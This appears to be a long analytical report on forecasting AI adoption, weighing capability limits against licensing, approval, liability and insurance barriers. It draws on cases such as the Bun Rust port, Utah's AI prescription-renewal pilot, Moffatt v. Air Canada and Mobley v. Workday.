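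The comparison works only if the task is the same. A bank's invoices may be more complicated than a freelancer's, and its mistakes may cost more. The timing of adoption helps identify what is limiting it. If capability is the limit, use should jump among freelancers and large firms together when a better model comes out. If organisations are the limit, large firms should follow freelancers much later.

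### Freelancers and small firms

No survey has tested this properly, but some individual cases are relevant. The owner of the website Gwern.net was negotiating with artists over ornamental capital letters, a job that might have taken months and cost thousands of dollars. He dropped the artists the same night that image generators became good enough. Patel, who runs a small business, has tried for years to build AI tools for it. He still hires people for tasks such as choosing the best clips from a transcript, because the models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job and don't improve with his feedback as an employee would.

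Neither man had an organisation in his way, yet they got opposite results because the model could do only one of the tasks. Two anecdotes prove little, but Patel's is some evidence that large organisations aren't the only cause of slow uptake.

McKinsey's survey is also a problem for them, since larger organisations were almost twice as likely as smaller ones to be scaling AI agents. However, the smaller organisations in the survey include companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, which also have committees.

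### AI-written code at the laboratories

As Alexander argues, the AI laboratories should have the fewest barriers to adopting AI. Amodei told Patel that AI was writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic, and that some of its engineers no longer wrote any. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) later gave a lower figure, over 80% of the code the company merged in May, presumably because the two figures count different things. Either way, programmers at Anthropic changed how they work within a few years.

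The effect on output was much smaller. Amodei guessed in February that coding models made the work 15% to 20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months before. A simple version of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, shows how this fits with the 90%:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI removes. A speed-up of 1.2 times means p is one sixth. If writing code took a third of the working time, the work would go only 1.5 times as fast even if AI removed all of that time.

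So in a company with almost no resistance to AI, most of the work still took people's time, which suggests that the models were not capable enough to do it. The rise from 5% to between 15% and 20% in six months also suggests that capability was the limit, because the models improved more in that time than the organisation can have changed, although staff were also learning to use them.

All these figures are a seller's own estimates. Patel reminded Amodei of a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less productive. Amodei replied that Anthropic is under too much commercial pressure to fool itself. The tools in that study are old, but the study is still a good reason to prefer measured output to impressions.

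### The Bun port

The best evidence that AI can make integration cheaper comes from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Anthropic bought it in December 2025 and uses it inside Claude Code. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that were causing crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how AI agents rewrote 535,496 lines of code in 11 days in May. He estimates that the work would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, and says the team would never have spared them for it.

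He first spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and two others, which couldn't see the writer's reasoning, looked for faults. An early attempt failed within minutes because the copies were undoing each other's work. Sumner watched the process for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when something went wrong.

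The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or $55,000 for each engineer-year it replaced. Those figures exclude Sumner's time and the later security reviews. The team found and fixed 19 new faults after the switch. Willison checked independently on 19 July and found the Rust version running inside Claude Code, so the change had reached ordinary users within ten weeks of the merge.

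This result matters beyond Bun because many large employers are stuck with old systems that take years to replace. But few of them could repeat it soon. A hospital's billing system, for example, usually has none of the advantages this project had. Bun came with tests that make over a million checks and work whatever language the program is written in, so the agents could find out whether their code was right. Sumner knew the whole program and could approve the result himself. He also had an unreleased model, and Bun's users had nothing new to learn.

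### Engineers at customers' sites

OpenAI and Anthropic also hire engineers, often called "forward-deployed engineers", to work alongside customers. These engineers connect models to the customer's data, learn how staff actually do their work and adapt the product to it. Both companies know their models' abilities well and would save money if the models could do this alone. Their continued hiring suggests that integration still needs people, at least for large customers.

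It doesn't show why. The models may be unable to do the work, or customers may want someone they can question and hold to account. The number of customers each engineer can serve would be a more useful measure than the number of engineers. A company may hire more engineers only because it has more customers, which doesn't show how fast each installation goes. If AI is speeding its own adoption, the number of customers per engineer should rise quickly.

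### AI-run firms

The claim that AI can run whole firms has the least evidence to support it. In *Four ways econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), Byrnes lists founding and running companies among the things AGI would do, but says AGI doesn't exist yet.

Small firms run by people who use AI well are more plausible rivals for now. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a blog post replying to Citadel, accepts that institutions adopt slowly but asks whether upstarts could overtake them. Its example is Aella, an independent researcher who used Claude to make better data graphics than New Zealand's statistics agency ever had. The post also notes that very productive and much less productive firms survive in the same industries, which suggests that competition does not remove less productive firms quickly.

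### What this does to the forecast

So far, AI clearly makes integration cheaper in software that has good tests. No model yet works as a general drop-in worker, and missing capability probably explains more of today's slow uptake than people who expect AI to spread slowly think.

The strongest evidence for the slow view would be freelancers and tiny firms handing whole jobs to AI for several years while large firms with the same models kept people doing them. If large firms followed within a year or two, that would support the fast view, especially in work such as bookkeeping or claims handling, where less of the knowledge is written down than in programming. If even freelancers keep doing those jobs themselves, the models still aren't good enough, and the dispute over how fast AI will spread remains unresolved.

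A true drop-in worker would also bring the redesign milestone closer, because an employer that relied on one couldn't stop using AI without hiring people. If Patel is right about learning on the job, such a system might arrive in the early to mid-2030s. If it then took Amodei's one to five years to spread, the milestone would fall between the early 2030s and about 2040. Both men are guessing, and Amodei's lag is for revenue rather than for reaching half of all employees. The central estimate can stay in the early 2040s, but the 2030s should get more weight than the history of electricity and computers alone would justify.

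## Account for licensing and approval rules

Even an AI system as good as an experienced doctor could not legally practise medicine on its own in most of the United States. State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe drugs, and software generally can't hold a licence.

Rules can delay AI in three ways. Occupational licences limit who may do a job. Product approval limits what a company may sell, such as a medical device, a vehicle or an aircraft. Reimbursement rules determine what an insurer will pay for. Meeting one of these requirements doesn't satisfy the others, so a hospital may be allowed to buy an AI device but earn nothing by using it. More and more laws also allow AI to help with a decision but require a person to make or review it.

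### How many workers hold a licence

In 2025, 21.6% of employed Americans held a licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. A licence here means legal authority from a government agency to work in an occupation.

| Occupation group | Share with a licence |
|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 71.3% |
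| Legal | 59.8% |
| Education, training and library | 48.3% |
| Community and social services | 36.1% |
| Business and financial operations | 17.3% |
| Transportation and material moving | 15.6% |
| Office and administrative support | 8.9% |
| Computer and mathematical | 6.4% |

The 21.6% figure overstates how much work the law reserves for people. It counts everyone who holds a licence, including a nurse who now sells software. Licensed workers also spend much of their time on tasks that don't require a licence, such as typing up notes. Many, such as electricians, do physical work that current AI could do little of even if the law allowed it.

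About 13% of employed Americans are licensed and work in management, professional and related occupations, where AI can do more of the work. Programmers and office staff rarely need a licence, which is one more reason not to assume that medicine or law will adopt AI as fast as programming has.

### How AI medical devices reach the market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three main routes for approving a medical device. Under 510(k) clearance, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for the riskiest devices.

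Of the 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's list in July 2025, 96% had come through the 510(k) route, according to the FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The agency authorised 253 in 2024, compared with ten in the decade after 1995. The vendor IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports that the FDA's list had grown to 1,614 entries by September 2026, 76% of them in radiology. The FDA warns that its list isn't exhaustive.

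The FDA hasn't stopped companies from selling narrow AI tools, and it requires less proof to clear them than many people would expect. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices listed up to 2023. Only 53% came with any report of a study, and just six of those studies were randomised trials. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) give a more recent count in their title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Easy clearance may therefore shift some of the delay to hospitals and insurers, which have little evidence that a cleared device makes patients healthier.

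The 510(k) route also favours products that resemble older ones. Programs that mark suspicious spots on scans have many predecessors, while chatbots that discuss any symptom have few. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an FDA spokesperson said in July 2026 that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. A few weeks earlier, however, UpDoc had announced FDA clearance for a product that uses a large language model to talk to patients between appointments and adjust their doses within limits their doctor sets. The two statements may be compatible if the agency doesn't regard UpDoc's product as a chatbot. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) calls the clearance the first of its kind, and later companies can cite UpDoc's product as a predecessor.

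### Who pays for medical AI

American doctors and hospitals bill insurers by code, and a service without a code is hard to charge for. In January 2026 the fee schedule of Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, had 26 codes for clinical AI. Manatt Health notes that only three were permanent, while the rest were temporary and exist mainly to collect data on use. One code can cover several products, but 26 is still very few compared with about 1,600 devices.

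*Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* reports that more than 90% of US health systems use AI in radiology, but that adoption outside imaging remains slow, and health systems consistently name the lack of direct payment as a key barrier. Hospitals can't bill for much of what AI does best, such as working out which patients are likely to become seriously ill. A tool can still pay for itself if it saves enough staff time, which helps explain why a hospital might buy a note-taking tool that has no billing code. That incentive is weaker for tools that mainly benefit patients.

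Payment rules can also speed up adoption. In July 2026 Medicare began ACCESS, a ten-year trial that pays at most $180 to $360 per patient per year to manage chronic illness. Manatt Health says this is far below current rates for comparable services, so the more than 150 organisations taking part are expected to rely heavily on automation. If the trial succeeds, an insurer's payment limits could lead clinics to redesign their work faster than a new AI model would.

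### Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

Utah is the clearest test of whether a state can move quickly. In January 2026 the state agreed to let an AI from Doctronic, a health technology company, renew prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that Utah promised not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company kept to a contract with safety and privacy terms. The state didn't have to rewrite its medical licensing law.

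Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) describes how patients renew prescriptions through Doctronic's chatbot. A patient uploads identification and a selfie and pays $4. The chatbot checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, asks about the patient's medical history, and then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor. It covers about 190 common drugs and can't issue new prescriptions, change treatment or handle controlled substances. Because patients pay the fee themselves, Doctronic doesn't need a billing code.

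When Doctronic's pilot launched in Utah, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that doctors were planned to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the AI would handle that class alone. Seven months later, doctors were still checking every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a next phase in which the company would check a 10% sample.

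In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed 91% of the time. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of them, counting cases where a second doctor overruled the first. When the AI referred a case on clinical grounds, doctors thought it had been too cautious 31% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the sample was small and the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic. The state has begun an independent review.

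A made-up example shows how much the checking matters. Suppose a doctor takes three minutes to handle a renewal and one minute to check the AI's work. Out of 100 requests, the AI renews 72 and refers 28.

| | Minutes checking renewals | Minutes on referred cases | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 300 |
| Doctor checks every renewal | 72 | 84 | 156 |
| Doctor checks 10% of renewals | 7 | 84 | 91 |
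| No checks | 0 | 84 | 84 |

Moving from full checks to a 10% sample would save 65 minutes, and abolishing checks would save only seven more. A state could therefore get most of the benefit while still requiring some human review. With a 10% sample, the doctor would spend nearly all the remaining time on cases the AI refers. If 31% of those referrals were unnecessary, eliminating them would save another 26 minutes.

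### The objections in Utah and beyond

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after it took effect, and in April it called on the state to suspend the pilot. The board's chairman, Alan Smith, is a family doctor. Speaking for himself, he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. He gave the example of blood thinners, which are on the list and become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The state refused to suspend the pilot but promised to consult the board about future ones, and it has since removed several drugs from the list.

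Smith's objection is reasonable because the AI depends on what patients tell it, and a patient may not know about an ulcer. But a busy doctor who approves a refill without seeing the patient has the same problem. A fair test would compare the AI's refills with ordinary ones, and nobody has published that comparison. Doctronic's earlier evidence was about other tasks. In one company study of 500 consultations, the AI's diagnoses matched doctors' diagnoses 80% of the time, and the company told regulators that the AI's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases.

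The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit after about three months. An outside team had found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the system.

It is also unclear whether Utah has the authority to allow this. States regulate doctors and the FDA regulates devices, and an AI that prescribes looks like both. The FDA hasn't intervened so far, though a later administration could. A bill in Congress would let AI prescribe with a state's approval, but it hasn't left committee, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

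The *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) from the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank, proposes a more permanent solution in which states license AI as a type of healthcare provider instead of regulating it as a device. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced bills based on it that included a two-year provisional licence under state supervision, but both legislatures adjourned for the year without passing them.

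### Therapy

In therapy, by contrast, most new laws restrict AI. Following a pattern Illinois set in 2025, Colorado and Maine passed laws in 2026 that let licensed therapists use AI only for administrative or supplementary support. AI may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with a client, and a therapist must review any treatment plan it drafts. Nevada also bars AI from providing behavioural health care directly, according to Avalere Health's *State Oversight of AI in Healthcare*. Colorado also prohibited insurers from paying for psychotherapy by an AI system.

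These laws work better against companies that openly sell therapy than against a general chatbot that someone talks to about a divorce. Pennsylvania is testing how far the older law reaches. In May 2026 it sued the makers of Character.AI, a chatbot service, for practising medicine without a licence. One of the service's characters had allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist and given a false licence number. No court has yet decided whether a developer can break a medical licensing law in this way.

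### Law

American states also forbid practising law without a licence. Giving general information about evictions is usually allowed, but advising a particular tenant on how to fight one may not be. This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, which can do both in a single answer.

Utah has loosened the licensing requirement for providing legal services, while Arizona has changed who can own a law firm. In 2020 Utah's Supreme Court opened a sandbox, a supervised trial in which approved companies could offer legal services through software or people who weren't lawyers. Since 2021 Arizona has let people who aren't lawyers own law firms, which makes it easier for a technology company to invest in one, but the firm still needs lawyers to practise law.

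Clients can easily avoid the restriction, because people may generally represent themselves in court and can use AI to write their own court papers. Lawyers can use AI too, and the steep rise in their use that Alexander cites suggests that licensing hasn't stopped them. Licensing mainly protects the lawyer's role as intermediary between the AI and the client.

### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi replaces a licensed driver with a product, so its operator deals mostly with vehicle regulators. In California, a company needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run cars without a driver and from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. Arizona has had much lighter rules.

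Waymo, the largest American operator, opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, day and night, in August 2023. Permits probably explain only part of the gap of almost three years, because San Francisco's hills and crowded streets also make it harder to drive in than Phoenix. Waymo said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. Once a company has permission, it still needs cars, depots and local testing, so the permit date alone is a poor predictor of ridership.

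Local regulators can also withdraw permission. California suspended the permits of Cruise, Waymo's main rival, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. A company that plans around today's rules has to consider that a serious accident could change them.

### Requirements for human review

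Some rules apply across many occupations. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight on "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring and for judging creditworthiness. The EU has postponed the start of those duties from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and machinery, it has postponed them from August 2027 to August 2028. As of December 2026, these duties are therefore not slowing adoption directly, though careful employers may already be preparing for them.

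In September 2026 California banned employers from firing people based solely on an AI decision. Alabama, Colorado, Georgia and Minnesota also passed laws in 2026 barring health insurers from refusing coverage based on AI's judgement without human review, and Georgia requires the reviewer to be a licensed healthcare provider, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

These laws don't stop an employer or insurer from using AI to prepare every decision. How much they delay adoption depends on what counts as a review. A manager who clicks "approve" 200 times an hour adds almost no cost and almost no protection. If courts or regulators require the reviewer to read the file, the saving could shrink to the difference between the cost of reading it and the cost of writing the first draft. Few of the laws have been in force long enough to know which kind of review will be required.

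### Whether people can get round the rules

People already consult chatbots instead of licensed professionals. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. Nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have seen a doctor. A chatbot can replace a professional only where advice is enough. It can suggest that a mole looks suspicious, but it can't order the biopsy, and a pharmacist won't accept its prescription outside an arrangement like Utah's.

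Governments that want AI adopted can loosen or delay rules quickly. Utah waived its rules without passing a new law, and the EU postponed its requirements before they took effect. In May 2026, Colorado narrowed its broad AI law a few weeks before it was due to start, removing the requirement that organisations using AI assess its impact.

But the American record for 2026 is mixed at best, and most states haven't shown that they want to follow Utah's example. Governors had signed 29 of more than 280 state bills on AI in healthcare by the summer. Manatt Health counts seven new laws on the use of AI in care, most of which restrict it or add duties, and six on its use by insurers. Only one new law, in Connecticut, moved towards a sandbox, and it only calls for a plan by January 2028. Texas has had an AI sandbox since the start of 2026, with no publicly reported use.

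The more important way around licensing rules is for professionals to use AI under their own licences. Texas explicitly allows this for diagnosis and treatment if the practitioner personally reviews the AI's output, according to the law firm Akerman. A 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, found that 22% of healthcare businesses had adopted specialised AI tools, ten times the share in 2023. So licensing can coexist with rapid adoption, but the number of professionals still limits output, much as the supply of human reviewers held back the software company that doubled its code.

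Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute attributes most of the resistance to doctors' fears for their income. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, doesn't oppose AI prescribing but thinks Utah should have demanded evidence on renewals before the launch. Both points can be true, but they suggest different forecasts. Good trial results would satisfy Bressman but wouldn't remove a doctor's financial reason to object.

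### How much work the rules can delay

About 13% of American workers hold licences in managerial and professional jobs. If they spend a third to a half of their time on work that only licence holders may do, that work makes up about 4% to 7% of all work. Transportation and material moving employs 7% of workers, and if half of them drive for a living, vehicle rules affect another 3% to 4%. Together, licensing and vehicle rules affect roughly a tenth of all work. This is a rough upper estimate of the effect of today's rules, because AI can't yet do much of the work they restrict.

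Utah's pilot and the gap between Phoenix and San Francisco suggest that licensing and approval rules delay AI by about two to four years in places that want the technology. Elsewhere, a delay of five to fifteen years seems plausible, because each state has to act separately and a serious accident could stop the process. These estimates are guesses from a handful of cases.

Licensing and approval rules should hardly affect the first milestone, weekly use of AI by half of workers, because professionals can use AI and still make the decisions themselves. The rules matter more for redesigned work. In the extreme case, none of the 21.6% of workers with licences would have an employer that had redesigned its work around AI. For half of all workers to have such an employer, 64% of those without licences would need one, rather than 50%. Electric motors' share of factory power rose by about 2.5 percentage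 points a year in the 1920s, and at that pace the extra 14 points would take between five and six years.

That case is far too pessimistic. A hospital that depends on AI for its scans, records and scheduling would count as redesigned even if a doctor still signed every prescription. If the rules held back the employers of only a third of licensed workers, the share needed among everyone else would be 54%, and the delay would be between one and two years. The history of computers probably doesn't include much of this delay, because no state required a licence to use spreadsheets, so it is reasonable to add about a year to the central estimate for redesigned work. That still leaves the estimate in the early 2040s.

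## Account for liability and insurance

A firm may be free to use AI for a job and still hold back because it doesn't know who will pay for the AI's mistakes. Suppose a firm automates 100,000 decisions a year, such as which small insurance claims to pay, and saves $5 on each, or $500,000 in all. The AI gets 0.1% of them wrong, and each error costs $4,000 in compensation and legal fees. Those 100 errors cost $400,000, which leaves the firm $100,000 better off in an average year.

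If the errors are independent, so that one doesn't make another more likely, the firm can budget for them. In about 95% of years it would have between 80 and 120 errors, costing $320,000 to $480,000.

A fault in the model could cost far more. If an update makes the AI misread one kind of document, and 1% of the year's decisions go wrong as a result, the firm makes 1,000 errors, which cost $4 million, or 40 years of average gains. Using the AI still pays on average if the chance of such a fault is below 2.5% a year, because 2.5% of $4 million is $100,000, the average yearly gain without one. The firm gains $20,000 a year on average if the chance is 2% and loses $100,000 if it is 5%, but few firms could tell which figure is closer to their actual risk.

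Even at 2%, a firm with less than $4 million to spare might refuse, since one bad year could bankrupt it. It would be more willing if it knew the developer would pay. When neither side knows how a court would divide liability, the firm may set money aside for the loss while the developer raises its price to cover the same loss. The project may not be able to afford both.

### Who might have to pay

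Suppose an AI tool misses a dangerous drug interaction, a doctor signs the prescription, and the patient is harmed. The patient can sue the doctor for negligence, but must show that the doctor took less care than a reasonable doctor would have. The clinic is generally liable for its employees' negligence, and may also be at fault for choosing or supervising the tool badly. The patient may instead be able to sue the developer under product liability law. Strict product liability requires proof that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

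The clinic might then try to recover its costs from the developer under their contract. But software contracts usually cap what the vendor owes, often at about a year's fees. If the firm with the $4 million loss paid $50,000 a year for its model, such a cap would leave it with $3.95 million of the loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan also leaves losses from an AI agent with the customer.

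The doctor has the least reason to take the risk, because the clinic keeps most of the savings while the doctor's licence and reputation are at stake.

Discrimination law matters most in hiring and lending. In the United States, an employer can be liable for "disparate impact", which means using a practice that excludes people in a protected group at a much higher rate than others, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

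### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot said passengers could claim the discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy didn't allow that, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees.

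The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. But its reasoning is ordinary, since a company is already responsible for the information it gives customers on the rest of its website. This part of the law is fairly predictable for a firm that offers a chatbot to the public.

### Mobley v. Workday

It is much less clear when the company that sells an AI tool must pay. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to process applications, and was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

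Workday replied that it only sells software. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal discrimination law covers "any agent" of an employer, and she held that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, even if the vendor's software does the rejecting.

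To explain why this matters, she imagined a vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers using it don't know, so they haven't discriminated intentionally. If the vendor weren't liable as their agent, it seems nobody would be.

The case has since grown, but no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. In May 2025 Judge Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join his age claim. She used a loose standard, close to asking whether the claim was plausible, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 she let most of an expanded complaint go ahead, including claims under California law from people who live and applied for jobs outside California. The law firm Duane Morris advises employers in *The Class Action Weekly Wire* to check the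 compensation and audit terms in their vendor contracts.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse broader class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison proves little without rejection rates, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

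Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported Mobley, but in April 2025 President Trump told the agency and the Justice Department to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims.

States are adding their own rules. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. In *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, Mills (2026) calls this provision the strictest of its kind in the country. Most other American disputes over AI errors fall under older state law on negligence, contracts and product liability, which courts must apply case by case.

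### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles more of these questions, but only for certain kinds of harm. It defines software as a product and applies to products first sold or put into use after 8 December 2026. The manufacturer is liable without proof of carelessness. A company counts as the manufacturer if it puts its own name on somebody else's product, or if it substantially modifies a product and then puts it into use. The second rule could make some firms wary of adapting a model to their own work.

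The directive also makes defects in AI easier to prove. A court must presume that a product was defective if the company fails to hand over relevant evidence when ordered to, or if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company may try to rebut either presumption. It can't avoid liability by showing that the defect came from a later software update that it controlled, and it can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may narrow this defence in some cases.

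But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the loss of data that isn't used for work. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI can't claim for the lost money alone. The directive therefore does a lot to clarify who pays for errors by medical software and driverless cars, but little to clarify who pays for errors in the insurance, banking and office work where AI could spread soonest.

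EU countries are also writing the directive into national law at different speeds. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in October that Germany was well advanced and Spain was still at an early stage. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Ireland had published no draft law as of 4 December, five days before the deadline. Until a country passes its own law, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company.

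The EU had planned a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over AI when the claim depends on somebody's fault. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the case for trying again. The year's incidents with AI agents have made that case more pressing. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are divided.

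Italy has gone ahead alone with a decree on AI liability. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* says the decree, in force since 30 September 2026, lets courts presume an AI system caused the harm unless the defendant shows otherwise. People harmed by AI can also claim directly from the defendant's liability insurer. Britain is further behind. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) says the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, has proposed treating software and AI as products but won't publish its final report until late 2027.

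### What insurers have excluded

Even when the law is clear about who pays for harm, that party may still want insurance. For now, many firms have some unintended cover for AI because their older liability policies neither mention it nor exclude it.

Insurers have started to remove liability cover for generative AI. Verisk, whose ISO unit writes the standard wording that many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third removes cover for injury and damage from a firm's products or finished work. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a broad definition of generative AI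 that includes any trained system able to create "content or responses".

These exclusions apply to general liability policies, which mostly don't cover purely financial mistakes anyway. The firm with 100,000 automated decisions would instead claim on its errors and omissions policy, which covers bad professional work. W.R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for these policies and for those that protect directors and trustees. It bars claims over almost any use of AI, and even over a failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI.

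AIG, W.R. Berkley and Great American have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, but an insurer that gets permission may never use it. In July 2026, a Verisk vice-president who helped write the standard exclusions told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects insurers to add some version of the exclusions to most types of policy quickly. She also thinks some insurers will hold back, since customers who use AI everywhere won't want a policy that excludes it, and others may charge extra to cover the risk.

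Insurance against computer attacks developed in much this way. Insurers first covered such attacks without meaning to, then excluded them, and then sold separate policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. Separate AI policies already exist. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover for AI errors with backing from underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with an audit standard called AIUC-1, which sets security, safety and reliability requirements for AI agents. Little public data exists on what these policies have paid out.

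### Why a shared fault is hard to insure

To price a risk, an insurer needs records of past losses, losses that don't all happen together, and causes clear enough to show whether the policy applies. AI risks fall short on all three. The insurance broker Gallagher found 137% more AI-related lawsuits in 2025 than in 2024, but the two largest categories it listed were patents and copyright, so these cases provide little evidence of how often an AI gets an insurance claim wrong.

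Correlation is the hardest problem to fix. The table assumes that an insurer covers 1,000 firms like the one with 100,000 decisions, and that a model fault has a 2% chance of occurring each year.

| Risk covered at 1,000 firms | Average claims a year | Claims in a 1-in-100 bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | $400 million | $403 million |
| Model faults, where every firm uses a different model | $80 million | $124 million |
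| Model faults, where every firm uses the same model | $80 million | $4 billion |

When firms use different models, about 20 of them have a fault in a typical year, and the other firms' premiums cover the claims. If they all use the same one, the insurer pays nothing in most years and then owes $4 billion at once, equal to 50 years of average claims.

If the firms all use the same model, the insurer has to keep far more money in reserve, and its investors expect a return on that money. At a return of 8% a year, the premium for each firm is about $84,000 if the firms use different models and about $390,000 if they all use the same one. The AI is worthwhile only if the firm pays $100,000 or less. An insurer that also covers ships and houses could use the same reserves for several risks and charge less, but probably not enough to bring the premium down from $390,000 to $100,000.

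The insurer also can't learn the true chance of a fault from a few years without one. If that chance were 15% a year, well above the level at which the firm starts to lose money, four years would still pass without a fault about half the time. Each new model makes the record of earlier models less useful.

Ordinary software has already failed this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. Mobley's case also depends partly on whether many customers shared one system. According to Duane Morris, the plaintiffs want one ruling for everyone because they say Workday used the same screening system across its customers. Workday answers that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer decides whether to use them. If the plaintiffs are right, a single defect could lead to claims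 from applicants to hundreds of employers.

Monitoring can greatly reduce the problem. If the firms caught the shared fault after one month instead of a year, each would lose about $333,000 rather than $4 million, and the premium would fall to about $33,000, leaving the firm with a gain. An audit standard that required customers to test every update could therefore make an uninsurable use of AI insurable, provided the tests catch the faults that matter.

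### Whether liability really slows adoption

There is little direct evidence that liability affects how quickly firms adopt AI. Surveys of firms' legal worries tend to group liability with privacy, copyright and regulation, and no good study separates its effect from theirs.

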